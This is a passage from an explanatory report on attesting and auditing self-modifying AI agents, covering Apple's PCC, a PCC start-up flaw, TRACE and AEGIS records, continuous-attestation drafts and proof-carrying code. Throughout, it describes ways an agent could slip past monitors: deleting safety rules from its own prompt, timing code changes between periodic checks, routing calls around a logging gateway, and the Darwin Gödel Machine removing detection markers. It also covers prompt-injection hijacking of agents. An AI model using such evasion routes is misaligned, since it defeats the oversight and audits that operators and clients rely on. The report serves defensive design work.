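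Logging every version of the agent would not show that any of them was safe. An entry in Apple's log means Apple built and approved the release. If the agent could add its own entries, every version it logged would satisfy $m(B) \in \mathcal{L}$, including one without the request counter. The check would reject only versions that the agent or the company had not logged. Someone would still have to review each version to reject harmful ones, as with changes to the Proof-of-Guardrail image.

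Some things that affect a server's behaviour can also change despite Apple's rule. The table of contents that ConductAtlas captured lists settings Apple can change while a server is running and data files it can distribute to servers. A setting might explain why the live servers skipped the signature check, though Dittmar and colleagues did not establish the cause. An auditor who approved the example company's gateway would therefore need to know which settings could switch off a safeguard, and clients would need evidence of those settings' current values.

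PCC now runs agents. One coordinates tools across several servers, and another holds conversations and keeps a limited amount of information between requests. These agents can take different actions each time without new code, because a language model's instructions are data. For the same reason, the example agent could delete a safety rule from its own prompt without breaking a ban on new software. The company could apply Apple's approach more easily to its gateway than to the agent, by logging and publishing each gateway release.

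### A flaw in genuine start-up code

Approved software can contain mistakes even if no new code is added. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found one in the program that prepares a PCC server during start-up. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (31 July 2026) reports that the flaw let an attacker write files with full administrator privileges. Selmanaj used it to redirect the server's telemetry, the measurements it reports about its own operation, to his own machine. The telemetry included data related to the AI requests the server was processing, according to Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026).

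The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), assumes an attacker in a privileged network position, meaning someone who already controls part of the network that the server depends on. An insider at a data centre might have that access, but an ordinary iPhone user would not.

Selmanaj demonstrated the attack in the Virtual Research Environment, not on a live server handling users' requests. Apple says everything above the kernel runs there exactly as it does on a real server, though Apple adapted the boot process and the kernel. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that Apple's real software contained the flaw, but weaker evidence of how easily someone could have exploited it in a data centre.

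Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records that Apple fixed the flaw by improving validation in PCC release 5E290.3. All earlier releases were affected. The public record appeared on 18 May, more than ten weeks before Sentry's account. Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000, the maximum in its 2024 list for exposing sensitive user data from a privileged network position.

Before the fix, a server with the flawed release could have passed all the phone's checks, because it was a genuine server running software from the log. The example company's promise about protected files could fail in the same way. If the approved operating system had a flaw that let someone write anywhere with full privileges, they could replace the company's policies while the measurements of the operating system still matched. Audit entries could also be diverted before they reached the log that clients read, even if the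 gateway had recorded every tool call correctly.

The flawed release also stays in an append-only log after the fix. A client that checked only whether a release was in the log would keep accepting it, so clients also need to set a minimum version, as they do for processor firmware.

Approved software can also misuse data by design. To show this, Husain and Nguyen built a small imitation of PCC's checks and two programs to run under it. One only processed photographs, while the other also kept data from which its 64-by-64-pixel input could be reconstructed almost perfectly. Both programs were in the log and passed attestation, and they returned identical files for all 27 test photographs. They do not claim that Apple keeps such data. Their test did not include the researchers who can examine Apple's published programs and might notice one that stored more than it should.

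Selmanaj's discovery shows that such researchers can find real faults. He found the flaw through the Virtual Research Environment and also examined the published source code. If Apple had released only the hashes, its attestation would still have worked, but he would have had no software to test. The example company could also publish its gateway and a way to run it, but it would probably have to pay someone to look for flaws as well, because a small company's gateway will not attract researchers as Apple's servers do.

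## TRACE and AEGIS: signed records of what an agent did

Apple's log lists the software its servers may run, but the example company's third promise concerns what its agent does while running. Clients can rely on a record of the agent's actions only if something other than the agent writes it. Two systems from 2026 produce such records. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a draft format for records that a gateway between an agent and its tools can sign. AEGIS monitors agents from the operating system of the machine they run on.

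### TRACE's backers

OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing products, presented version 0.1 of TRACE at an industry conference on 23 June 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it had accepted the specification. It said OPAQUE had developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. TII (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter rather than a founding collaborator.

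TRACE's software library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same library many times, so this figure doesn't show how many agents produce TRACE records. The specification is still a developer preview, and later versions may be incompatible with it. Its governance is also unsettled. The first announcements named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition, according to a correction to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026).

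The backers would profit if clients began to demand such records. AMD and Intel make processors that sign the underlying evidence, and Microsoft rents out machines that contain them. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) proposes keeping the format open while charging to vouch for records, much as certificate authorities do. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, concedes that a paid authority would bring back some of the concentration an open format is supposed to avoid. Anyone can check the cryptography, whoever sells it, but clients should carefully examine the sellers' claims about what it proves.

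### The fields of a record

AgenTrust, the open-source project that publishes the specification, gives a sample record for a payments agent in AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1*. It has these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Profile and time | The version of the format and the time of issue |
| Subject | An identifier for the agent |
| Model | The provider, name and version, and a hash of the model's weights |
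| Runtime | The type of enclave and its measurement |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version, and whether the gateway enforces them |
| Data class | How sensitive the data is, for example "confidential" |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the tool calls and the number of calls |
| Build provenance | The system that built the software, and a hash |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict on the attestation, and the policy it applied |
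| Transparency | The address of the record's entry in a public registry |
| Key | A public key tied to the one that signs the record |

The tool transcript serves as the audit record. In version 0.1 it holds only a hash and a count. By October 2026 AgenTrust's software had moved to version 0.2, which adds an entry for each call with the tool's name, the data class and the decision, according to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*. To protect privacy, these entries omit what the agent sent and received, so an auditor who needs that content has to find it elsewhere.

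The sample names a Claude model from Anthropic and gives a hash of its weights. A gateway can't hash the weights of a model that runs on another company's servers, so a client should ask where the hash came from.

None of the fields holds the agent's current prompts or code, so the agent can rewrite itself without making the record invalid. But the record also doesn't show which version of the agent made a call. To trace a harmful call to a particular edit, an investigator would also need a reliable history of the agent's edits.

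### Who signs it

AgenTrust's gateway, cMCP, produces TRACE records for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. The gateway runs in an enclave. When it starts, it hashes its own code, policy and settings, and ties the result to the attestation report. On AMD and Intel machines, the result goes into the report's free field. Software inside the virtual machine fills in that field, so clients also need to check the launch measurement, which identifies that software.

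The gateway signs records with a key that never leaves the enclave. The June 2026 documentation for *cMCP* explains that anyone who holds an ordinary software key can write a new log afterwards and sign it. With the key in an enclave, the company can't do this without breaking the enclave or forging its report. Siddique acknowledges that TEE.fail made such forgery possible for people with physical access.

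The gateway can also run without an enclave, for testing. It then signs records as usual but without hardware evidence, so a client who checked only the signature would be relying on a key that the company controls. The June version switched to this mode automatically if it found no suitable hardware. In that case, the newer version won't start unless the company has turned on development mode.

Siddique reports that the project has tested its verifier against genuine evidence from an AMD machine in Microsoft's cloud and an Intel machine in Google's, but not yet against genuine evidence from a TPM. The gateway treats its attestation as fresh for 24 hours by default, though a client can set a shorter limit when checking a record.

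### One tool call, from action to record

Suppose the example agent looks up an invoice at an outside accounting service.

1. The model requests the lookup, and the agent's program sends the request to the gateway. If the agent has another route to the service, the gateway may never see the call. MCP doesn't close off such routes. As Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out, the protocol has no built-in point where a policy applies before a call runs.
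2. The gateway compares the request with its policy and then allows it, refuses it or blanks out part of it. In "advisory" mode it logs a violation but lets the call proceed. In "silent" mode it neither blocks nor logs.
3. The gateway adds the call and its decision to a chain of hashes, much as a TPM extends a register.
4. The gateway forwards the request to the tool's server, which runs outside the enclave. The record doesn't cover what happens on that server. If the server looks up the wrong invoice, the record still shows only that the gateway allowed the call.
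5. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record that includes the start and end of the chain. If the machine loses power before then, clients may get no signed record of the calls already made. The company can reduce this risk by having the gateway sign after every call, but that isn't the default.
6. The company gives the record to the client, and an entry goes into the public registry. The registry is an append-only Merkle tree, so once outsiders have seen its root, nobody can quietly swap one record for another. Siddique described this step as still under development in July 2026. Until a record reaches the registry or a client, the company can withhold it.

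The first step matters most for an agent that rewrites itself, because it may give itself a new tool that connects to services directly. It may also edit files on the company's server with an ordinary command, without making an MCP call. The record will miss any of these actions that the agent's confinement doesn't block. AgenTrust's documentation describes a Linux sandbox for confining agents but labels it experimental.

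### What the signature proves

Suppose the agent makes five calls and only three go through the gateway. The gateway adds three entries to its chain, counts three calls and signs the record. A client can then verify that a key held in the approved gateway's enclave signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. Both conclusions are correct, but the record omits the two calls that bypassed the gateway.

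The chain would reveal the deletion of any of the three entries, but it never included the two calls that bypassed the gateway. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the gateway would number the calls it received one, two and three, with no gap. Khare makes the same point about AgentTrace, an open-source recorder for agent sessions. AgentTrace can detect changes to captured events, but no recorder can log an event it never receives.

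A client can find missing calls only by comparing the record with another source, such as the accounting service's own list of requests.

The gateway rules out invented entries like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, but the agent could still send a request that serves no purpose.

### How AEGIS watches from the operating system

Researchers at Texas Tech University and Nvidia developed AEGIS for computing clusters, where many scientists share machines and storage, and described it in *Attestation is All You Need*. Their main concern is that someone could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. Password checks don't stop a hijacked agent, because it has valid credentials and acts with an authorized user's permissions. Network filters can't read what it sends to its language model, because that traffic is encrypted.

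AEGIS therefore checks what each agent does against a constraint profile, a list of what its task allows. For the example agent, a profile could look like this:

| Type of constraint | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Data access | Read the policy folder but never write to it |
| Network | Connect only to five approved services, and send at most 50 MB in total |
| Tools | Run only the tools on a list |
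| Execution | Stop after eight hours |
| Data flow | Exchange no files with other agents |

Users can write a profile themselves, start from a template, or have a language model derive one from a description of the task. The AEGIS paper recommends human review where the stakes are high. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number so nobody can substitute a more permissive one.

A collector program on each machine observes six kinds of request that programs make to the operating system: opening, reading and writing files, connecting to other machines, sending them data, and starting programs. It does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Every second, the collector signs a bundle containing a list of the files the agent accessed, the amount of data it moved and a hash of its process state.

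A central verifier compares the bundles with the profile. It also sends the collectors random challenges so that they can't delay their reports. Because it receives evidence from the whole cluster, it can detect when one agent reads a file that another has just written. It records each decision in a hash-chained ledger. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

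The profile applies to the agent's actions, so it stays the same when the agent edits its own code. AEGIS also observes scripts the agent has written for itself, which have no reference value and might never pass through a tool-call gateway.

### What the tests showed

The researchers staged four kinds of attack. In the first three, the hidden instructions came from a file on shared storage, a temporary folder shared by jobs on the same machine, and a compromised tool, respectively. In the fourth, two hijacked agents cooperated, one leaving data for the other to send out.

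AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds, because each attack began halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds. Before detection, the agents had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack, which is enough for a password but too little for a scientific data set.

In separate simulations, the researchers switched off parts of the verifier to see what each contributed. One optional part searches tool outputs and messages between agents for known patterns of malicious instructions. Without it, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks and missed the compromised tool. Removing any one of the limits on data volume, the check for sensitive files or the comparison between agents also let one attack through. With only its rules about file paths, AEGIS caught none.

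An action counts as a violation only if the profile forbids it, so constraints work only if someone has thought of the right ones, as the researchers acknowledge. The percentages also come from four attacks that the researchers designed themselves, so the 75% result is weak evidence of how many attacks AEGIS would catch elsewhere. The comparison with other defences is limited in the same way because it used the same four attacks. A filter for outgoing data, a file-auditing system and a strict sandbox each caught two, and a tool that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none.

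AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions in six workflows. Some of these were deliberately close to the limits, such as a report that used almost all of its data budget. But 42 actions are too few to rule out a troublesome error rate. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate actions, and each action were independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be

$0.99^{42} \approx 0.66$

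or about two in three. At 100 requests an hour, a 1% error rate would mean 24 false alarms a day for the example agent.

The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. The collector added more overhead in a stress test that made only one kind of request. Opening files took 24% longer and reading them took 28% longer. In simulations of more realistic mixtures of work, the overhead ranged from 0.33% for calculation to 3.87% for jobs that mostly read and write data.

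### Who controls the recorder

The researchers assume that the attacker starts without administrator rights and never gets the verifier's signing keys. They also trust the kernel, the collectors and the job scheduler. These assumptions are reasonable for a university monitoring agents on its own cluster.

They don't hold for the example agent's clients. As administrator, the company would hold the verifier's keys and keep the ledger. It could rewrite the whole ledger unnoticed unless clients already had a hash from the original. AEGIS could give the company good evidence about its agent, but clients would have to trust the company that the evidence was genuine. Measured boot, which AEGIS doesn't include, could show them that the company had loaded the approved collector.

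The two systems would also record different things about the invoice lookup:

| | TRACE, with the cMCP gateway | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Between the agent and its tools | In the operating system |
| Record of the lookup | The tool's name, the data class and the decision | The connection and the amount of data sent |
| Actions outside the gateway | Missing | Recorded, if they use the requests AEGIS observes |
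| Signing key | In the gateway's enclave | With the collector, on a machine the operator controls |
| Response to a forbidden action | Refuses it, in enforcing mode | Reacts after the next report |

AEGIS would show that the agent had contacted the accounting service, but not that it had asked for an invoice. It also couldn't reliably count requests, because a program can send many over one connection. But it could show the agent opening a file in the policy folder, even if the agent used its own script and the gateway recorded nothing. An auditor with both records could look for connections in the AEGIS log that have no matching call in the TRACE record.

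### Observing and blocking

Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, addresses the problem of matching records from different systems. CAVA (Canonical Action Verification and Attestation) translates each recorded action $a$ into a standard description $C(a)$, with fields such as the tool, the operation and the target. It writes the selected fields in a fixed order and hashes them to get a fingerprint:

$F(a) = H(\text{canon}(C(a)))$

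If an agent publishes the same code once with a typed command and once through an MCP tool, both actions should get the same fingerprint. Someone who approved the action could then check that the agent did what they approved, whichever method it used.

CAVA also requires each record to disclose whether the recorder could block the action or only observe it. Wang considers overclaiming, such as selling observe-only logs as enforcement, the most important remaining risk. Wang's own installation runs in observe mode during normal development. Wang also warns that although signatures and hashes establish a record's integrity, a correctly attested action can still be a bad decision.

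CAVA scored perfectly on every measure in a benchmark of 96 scenarios and 384 variants, but Wang wrote the scenarios and treats the scores as a check on that set alone. Wang also has a commercial interest, because the paper presents CAVA as the open part of a paid product called OSuite. The distinction between observing and blocking is useful even without OSuite.

TRACE records this distinction in its policy field, which shows whether the gateway enforces the rules. A client should reject a record marked "advisory" if the company had promised to block forbidden calls, because the gateway would have logged those calls but let them through. AEGIS lets the first forbidden action happen and then tries to limit the damage. If the example agent overwrote one of the company's policies, AEGIS could record the change and suspend the agent within about a second, but the company would already have broken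 its promise about the folder.

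## Attestation for code that keeps changing: proposals from MITRE, the IETF and researchers

However often the client checks the agent, each check describes only one moment, and the agent's code may change before the action that the check was meant to authorise. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives an example from cloud computing. One component certifies an action as safe, and another carries it out later. In between, some other process may change the access rules or replace the keys, and the approved action is then no longer safe.

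### What a check every minute can miss

Suppose a verifier hashes the example agent's code every 60 seconds, and the agent makes a change that lasts for 20:

| Time | Event | Code in place |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The verifier checks the code, which passes | Approved |
| 12:00:10 | The agent removes the line that counts its requests | Changed |
| 12:00:15 | The agent sends 150 requests | Changed |
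| 12:00:30 | The agent restores the line | Approved |
| 12:01:00 | The verifier checks the code, which passes | Approved |

Both checks are accurate, but the company has still broken its promise of at most 100 requests an hour. The agent isn't necessarily hiding anything, since a program that patches a file for one task and then restores it would look the same.

If such a change starts at a random moment, the chance that a check falls within it is 20/60, or one in three. The chance that the verifier misses all of $n$ such changes is

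$\left(1 - \dfrac{20}{60}\right)^n$

which is 67% for one change, 30% for three and 2% for ten. If the agent times its changes to fall between checks, as in the table, the verifier misses every one. The verifier could instead check at unpredictable moments, averaging one a minute. The chance of missing a 20-second change is then $e^{-20/60}$, or about 72%, but the agent can no longer lower its risk by watching the clock.

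A check every 15 seconds would always catch a change that lasts 20 seconds, though possibly after the agent had sent its requests. Recording changes as they happen helps more. For example, IMA's log keeps the entry for a changed program even after the original is restored, though IMA still misses changes made only in memory.

The verifier can also check immediately before each important action. *Sovereign Execution Broker* does this by comparing the current state of the system with its state at approval. The acceptable age of a result depends on the action. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of communication between vehicles and roadside equipment, derives this limit from the physical situation at the time. Checking just before an action leaves less time for the system to change after the check, but it can still change unless something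 prevents that until the action is complete. A reference monitor avoids this problem for the requests it handles, because it carries out the same request it has just checked.

### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

MITRE, an organisation that runs research centres for the US government, published a draft standard for repeated checks in May 2026. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, version 0.9.6, criticise current practice for verifying an enclave at start-up and assuming that nothing changes afterwards. They divide the evidence into three layers:

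| Layer | What it covers | When the evidence is collected |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The processor, firmware and start-up sequence | Mainly at start-up |
| Image | The kernel, application packages, model files and settings | At start-up and when packages start or stop |
| Runtime | Kernel tables and modules, new programs, network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

A component called the appraiser, inside the enclave or next to it, compares this evidence with reference values and signs a verdict of pass, alert or fail. The raw evidence stays inside, which protects the company's secrets but means clients must rely on the appraiser's rules. A misconfigured appraiser could sign false passes, so Spina and colleagues advise attesting a hash of those rules too.

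After a failure, the server should lose the keys it needs to read its data, and its operator should replace it instead of repairing it in place. If the server stops sending evidence, its status changes to fail after two intervals, or two minutes by default. Spina and colleagues also suggest that a server's credentials last no longer than two to three intervals. A server that has just failed could therefore hold a working credential for up to three minutes unless someone revokes it.

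One proposal for AI systems is to hash the files that hold system prompts, filter rules and safety policies when the software loads them. It recommends keeping these rules in files of their own so that Linux can measure each one. Hashing model files at start-up would take too long because they can exceed 100 gigabytes, so the server instead verifies their integrity as it decrypts them.

The framework fits the example company's gateway much better than its agent. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that measuring files may miss scripts that a program loads or generates while running, so they also rely on monitoring the program's behaviour. The monitoring compares new programs and connections with a list of expected ones. If the agent built itself a new program, the server could fail this check and lose its keys. The company could receive alerts instead, but then the new program would keep running.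 Spina and colleagues leave attestation between agents, including repeated checks during a session, to future work.

MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) assumes that the processor works as specified and that its signing keys are secret, but the published hardware attacks have broken both assumptions. It also excludes physical attacks, which it leaves to the cloud provider, and attacks that alter only a program's data, with the example of changing a value that marks a user as an administrator. Resetting the gateway's request count to zero would be the same kind of attack, so the framework would not be expected to detect it. To address software being swapped after measurement but before it runs, the threat model proposes tying the measured hash to the client's connection. This identifies what the server measured but does not by itself keep the software from changing later.

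Nobody has yet tested the listed defences against a working implementation of the framework, and MITRE leaves that to later work. Six of the draft's authors are from MITRE, four are from Fr0ntierX and two are from Invary, and both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, the page that announces the draft, Fr0ntierX develops a platform for running software in enclaves, and Invary makes tools that check a running kernel. The draft's most thorough kernel check requires a specialised service like Invary's, which the threat model gives as the example. The draft doesn't require anyone to buy either company's product, and MITRE invited public comments on it until 31 August 2026.

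### Two internet drafts about agents

Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) deal with agents directly. In *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, Jiang and Wang (2025) consider an agent whose model, tools and policies change while its connection to another service stays open. Before a high-impact operation, that service must be able to get new evidence about the platform and the agent's current state, tied to the open connection. Getting this evidence should not require reconnecting.

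These requirements address the right problem, but Jiang and Wang do not specify how to meet them. Even if an accounting service asked the example agent for evidence before each payment, the hash of a newly rewritten agent would still not match any reference value.

Messous (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes standard fields for the evidence. They include hashes of the model and its input policy, an identifier for the training data, and a list of the online services that the agent may call. Software beneath the agent, not the agent, should report the model's hash. Messous recommends computing that hash from the model's file rather than the copy in memory. A hash computed this way would not reveal a change made after loading. The draft leaves prompts and tools to possible later extensions. The model's hash would therefore not have revealed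 the Darwin Gödel Machine's removal of its detection markers, and neither would an attestable audit.

Both documents are proposals by individuals. An Internet-Draft lapses after six months unless its authors update or replace it. Jiang and Wang's first version was due to expire on 17 May 2026 and Messous's second on 27 August. A more recent draft, AIMS, dated 6 July 2026, covers the related question of how agents prove their identity and authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) finds that AIMS covers more of that problem than any other single document. AIMS is also an individual proposal, and no IETF working group has adopted it.

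None of these drafts explains how a client should judge a version of the agent that nobody has seen. Researchers have suggested four approaches: attest only a part that stays fixed, approve every new version, attest a property instead of a hash, or require a proof with each change.

### Keeping one part fixed

A gateway or wrapper can stay the same while the agent changes, but placing it in a separate program makes each check slower. In *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times*, Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues (2026) put the fixed part inside the application's own process. They designed it to remain trustworthy even if an attacker later takes over the rest of the application.

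Their component, ARA, uses a recent feature of ARM processors, the type found in most phones. The feature divides a program's memory into numbered domains, and a register in the processor determines what the running code may do with each one. ARA starts first, so the device's existing attestation covers it. It checks the application for instructions that could change the register, sets the permissions, and then starts the application. Once running, the application cannot read or alter ARA's memory and can call ARA only through approved entry points.

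Joia Neto and colleagues used ARA to decrypt protected media and to record which parts of a program ran. Compared with using a separate process, the overhead was roughly 10 times lower for decryption and 50 times lower for recording. With overhead that low, a component could check an application far more often than once a minute.

The example company could use ARA to protect the request count or the key that signs the audit record. An agent written in Python could then rewrite its scripts, which the processor treats as data, but could not edit the count. As with a gateway, the company would still have to block every other route to outside services. ARA also works only if the operating system and hardware can be trusted, so it protects better against a compromised agent than against a company that attacks its own server.

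### Approving every new version

Surapani and colleagues propose tying an agent's credentials to hashes of its system prompt and tool list, the identity of its model, and the state of its memory. A change to any of these would invalidate the credentials until someone authorised the agent again. This is one suggestion in a review of 89 sources, and they did not build it.

The rule would stop the example agent from using its old credentials after deleting a safeguard, provided that something outside the agent computed the hashes. It would also interrupt the agent constantly, because its memory can change with every step and even a corrected comma in the prompt would require new authorisation. Surapani and colleagues note that text has to be hashed "meaningfully", which an ordinary hash does not do.

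A narrower rule would require new approval only after significant changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists changes that would normally void an agent's approval, including removing a critical control, gaining new access, and changing the model or its surrounding code in a way that could alter tested behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises attesting an agent again when it or its underlying model changes. Someone still has to decide whether each edit is significant, and if the agent decides, it can classify the removal of its request counter as a minor change.

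Approval by people is also slow. If the agent rewrote itself four times a day and an auditor needed two hours for each version, the reviews would fill an eight-hour working day. Automatic tests are faster but can miss changes. *ProbeID* (2026) sends test inputs to an agent's tools and compares the answers with earlier ones to check whether the tools have changed. Changes that the test inputs did not reach affected 9 of 16 tasks, and a full check could take up to 512 calls to a tool.

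An agent can also go wrong while its approved configuration stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent that reads a document containing instructions contrary to its task. The model, tools, credentials and settings don't change, so no rule about configuration changes would require new approval. Instead, a monitor detects that untrusted text is influencing the agent's actions, and the agent loses permission to execute trades but may still propose them.

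Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested a configuration check in a simulation of eight organisations whose agents sent one another requests. Before an agent ran, their program compared the agent's model, one of its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved values. Without this check, attacks that swapped the model always succeeded, while the agents' models stopped 81% of attacks that replaced the tool and 27% of those that changed the prompt by refusing the harmful requests. With the check, the system stopped all three kinds of attack every time.

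The check is much weaker as evidence for an outsider. It ran in the same process as the simulated agents, and nobody signed the results. Nguyen and Husain explain that a signature would have added nothing, because no separate, untrusted party produced the measurements. That is true of the simulation, but the example company is a separate, untrusted party to its clients. The program also identified the tool only by the names of its module and function, so an edit to the tool's code that kept those names would have passed the check.

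The check ran once per request, when the request entered the federation. Agents that the request reached later were not checked again. If the example agent passed this check and then rewrote its prompt while working on the request, the check would not detect the change.

Nguyen and Husain also released a software package that does use signed reports. It covers the prompt and tools as well as the model, so it covers more than Messous's draft. But the reports come from the caller's own host, and a compromised host can falsify them. If the example company ran that host, its clients would have to trust the company. The published test results come from the simulation, not from this package.

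### Attesting a property

Clients care whether the agent can write to the policy folder, and many versions of its code may be equally safe in that respect. In 2004, Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed attesting such properties directly. Their method, semantic remote attestation, relies on a trusted layer of software that runs programs written in a language such as Java. Clients check the hash of this layer, and the layer examines or restricts the programs and reports on their properties. A program can change and still pass attestation as long as it keeps the required property.

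*Attestation is All You Need* recounts how Sailer and colleagues linked attestation to the enforcement of access rules, and how a system called PRIMA extended file measurement to the flow of information between programs. A client might want to know that no information can flow from the agent's programs into the policy folder's files. That can remain true however often the agent rewrites those programs.

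Someone or something still has to establish that the property holds. An auditor can examine and certify a version, but each new version then needs another certificate. A trusted layer can enforce the property while the agent runs, but clients then depend on a fixed component, much as they do with a gateway. The remaining option is for a program to determine from the agent's code whether the property holds.

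*KNOX* (2026) enforces a policy at run time and produces evidence of each step. It derives the policy from the user's prompt, the applicable regulations and a few other inputs, then signs hashes of the policy and these inputs so that nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy. It also attests each model call and each decision by its monitor. A client can therefore check which policy applied and where it came from, but the attestation does not correct a policy that omits a necessary rule.

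### Rice's theorem

An automatic checker for the agent's code would remove the need for an auditor, but no checker can work for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how the code is written.

The policy folder provides an example. Suppose someone had a perfect checker that could tell, for any program, whether it would ever write to the folder. Take any program $P$ and build a new program $Q$ that does two things:

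1. It runs $P$ in a simulation, so that nothing $P$ does can affect the real folder.
2. If $P$ finishes, it writes one word to the folder.

$Q$ writes to the folder if and only if $P$ finishes. The checker's answer about $Q$ would therefore reveal whether $P$ ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

The theorem applies equally to fixed and self-modifying programs. *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (2026) restates the classical result that self-modifying code cannot compute anything that fixed code cannot. Self-modification adds a practical problem, because a proof about one version of a program may have to be redone for the next.

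A real server has finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every state the server might enter. But one gigabyte of memory alone has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, which is far too many to examine in practice.

Rice's theorem still allows useful checks. A checker can return "unknown", and the company can refuse to run any program that gets this result. Such a checker never has to approve a dangerous program, though it will reject some safe ones. Linux does this with eBPF programs, the small monitoring programs that AEGIS uses. Before loading each program, the kernel tries to establish that it will finish and use memory safely, and rejects it if it can't.

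Restricting the programs makes proofs easier. If the agent can write scripts only in a language with no command for writing files, no script can write to the policy folder, as long as the interpreter is correct. If the language also requires a fixed limit on every loop, a checker can calculate the largest number of requests a script could send. A script that repeats a loop at most 20 times, with four requests each time, sends at most 80. The company would still have to add up the requests from every script that ran in the same hour.

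A checker can also look for features of the code itself, which Rice's theorem doesn't cover. ARA's inspection does this by searching the application for particular instructions, so it doesn't have to predict what the application will do with them.

### A proof with each change

George Necula's proof-carrying code, which he presented in the 1990s, makes whoever writes a program supply the proof that it is safe. Finding a proof may be difficult, but checking one is mechanical. For the example agent, the procedure would be:

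1. An auditor writes a precise rule, for example that the agent's code can send requests only through the gateway.
2. The agent writes a new version of its code and a proof that this version obeys the rule.
3. A small, fixed program works out from the code what has to be true, and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the proof is valid, the system runs exactly the code that it checked. Otherwise the old version stays in place.

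Clients need to trust the rule, the checker and the system that runs the code, but not the agent or its reasons for making the change. The company could attest all three, because they stay the same when the agent changes. The agent could then rewrite itself as often as it could find proofs, without waiting for a person to approve each version.

Necula and Peter Lee first applied the idea to packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system's kernel. An agent's code is usually much larger and depends on libraries that the proof would also have to cover. But the agent wouldn't have to prove everything about itself. Proving that a new text-editing tool cannot write to one folder is a much narrower task than proving that a change is an improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to do.

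The checked code must also be the code that runs. If the agent could alter a file between steps 3 and 4, a valid proof would be attached to the wrong program. The system must therefore keep its own copy, check that copy, and prevent changes to it while it runs. This keeps the code from changing between check and use, though an attacker who can tamper with the server's memory could still change it.

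A proof about code also provides little assurance about what a language model will do. The model's instructions are text, and a new prompt may make it report a test that never ran. The rule therefore has to hold whatever the model writes, for example by letting only the program that runs a tool record the result. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a rule that every real tool call must produce a marker would have excluded the version that removed the markers, because no valid proof could have shown that this version obeyed the rule, but someone would have had to write the rule before the agent made the change.
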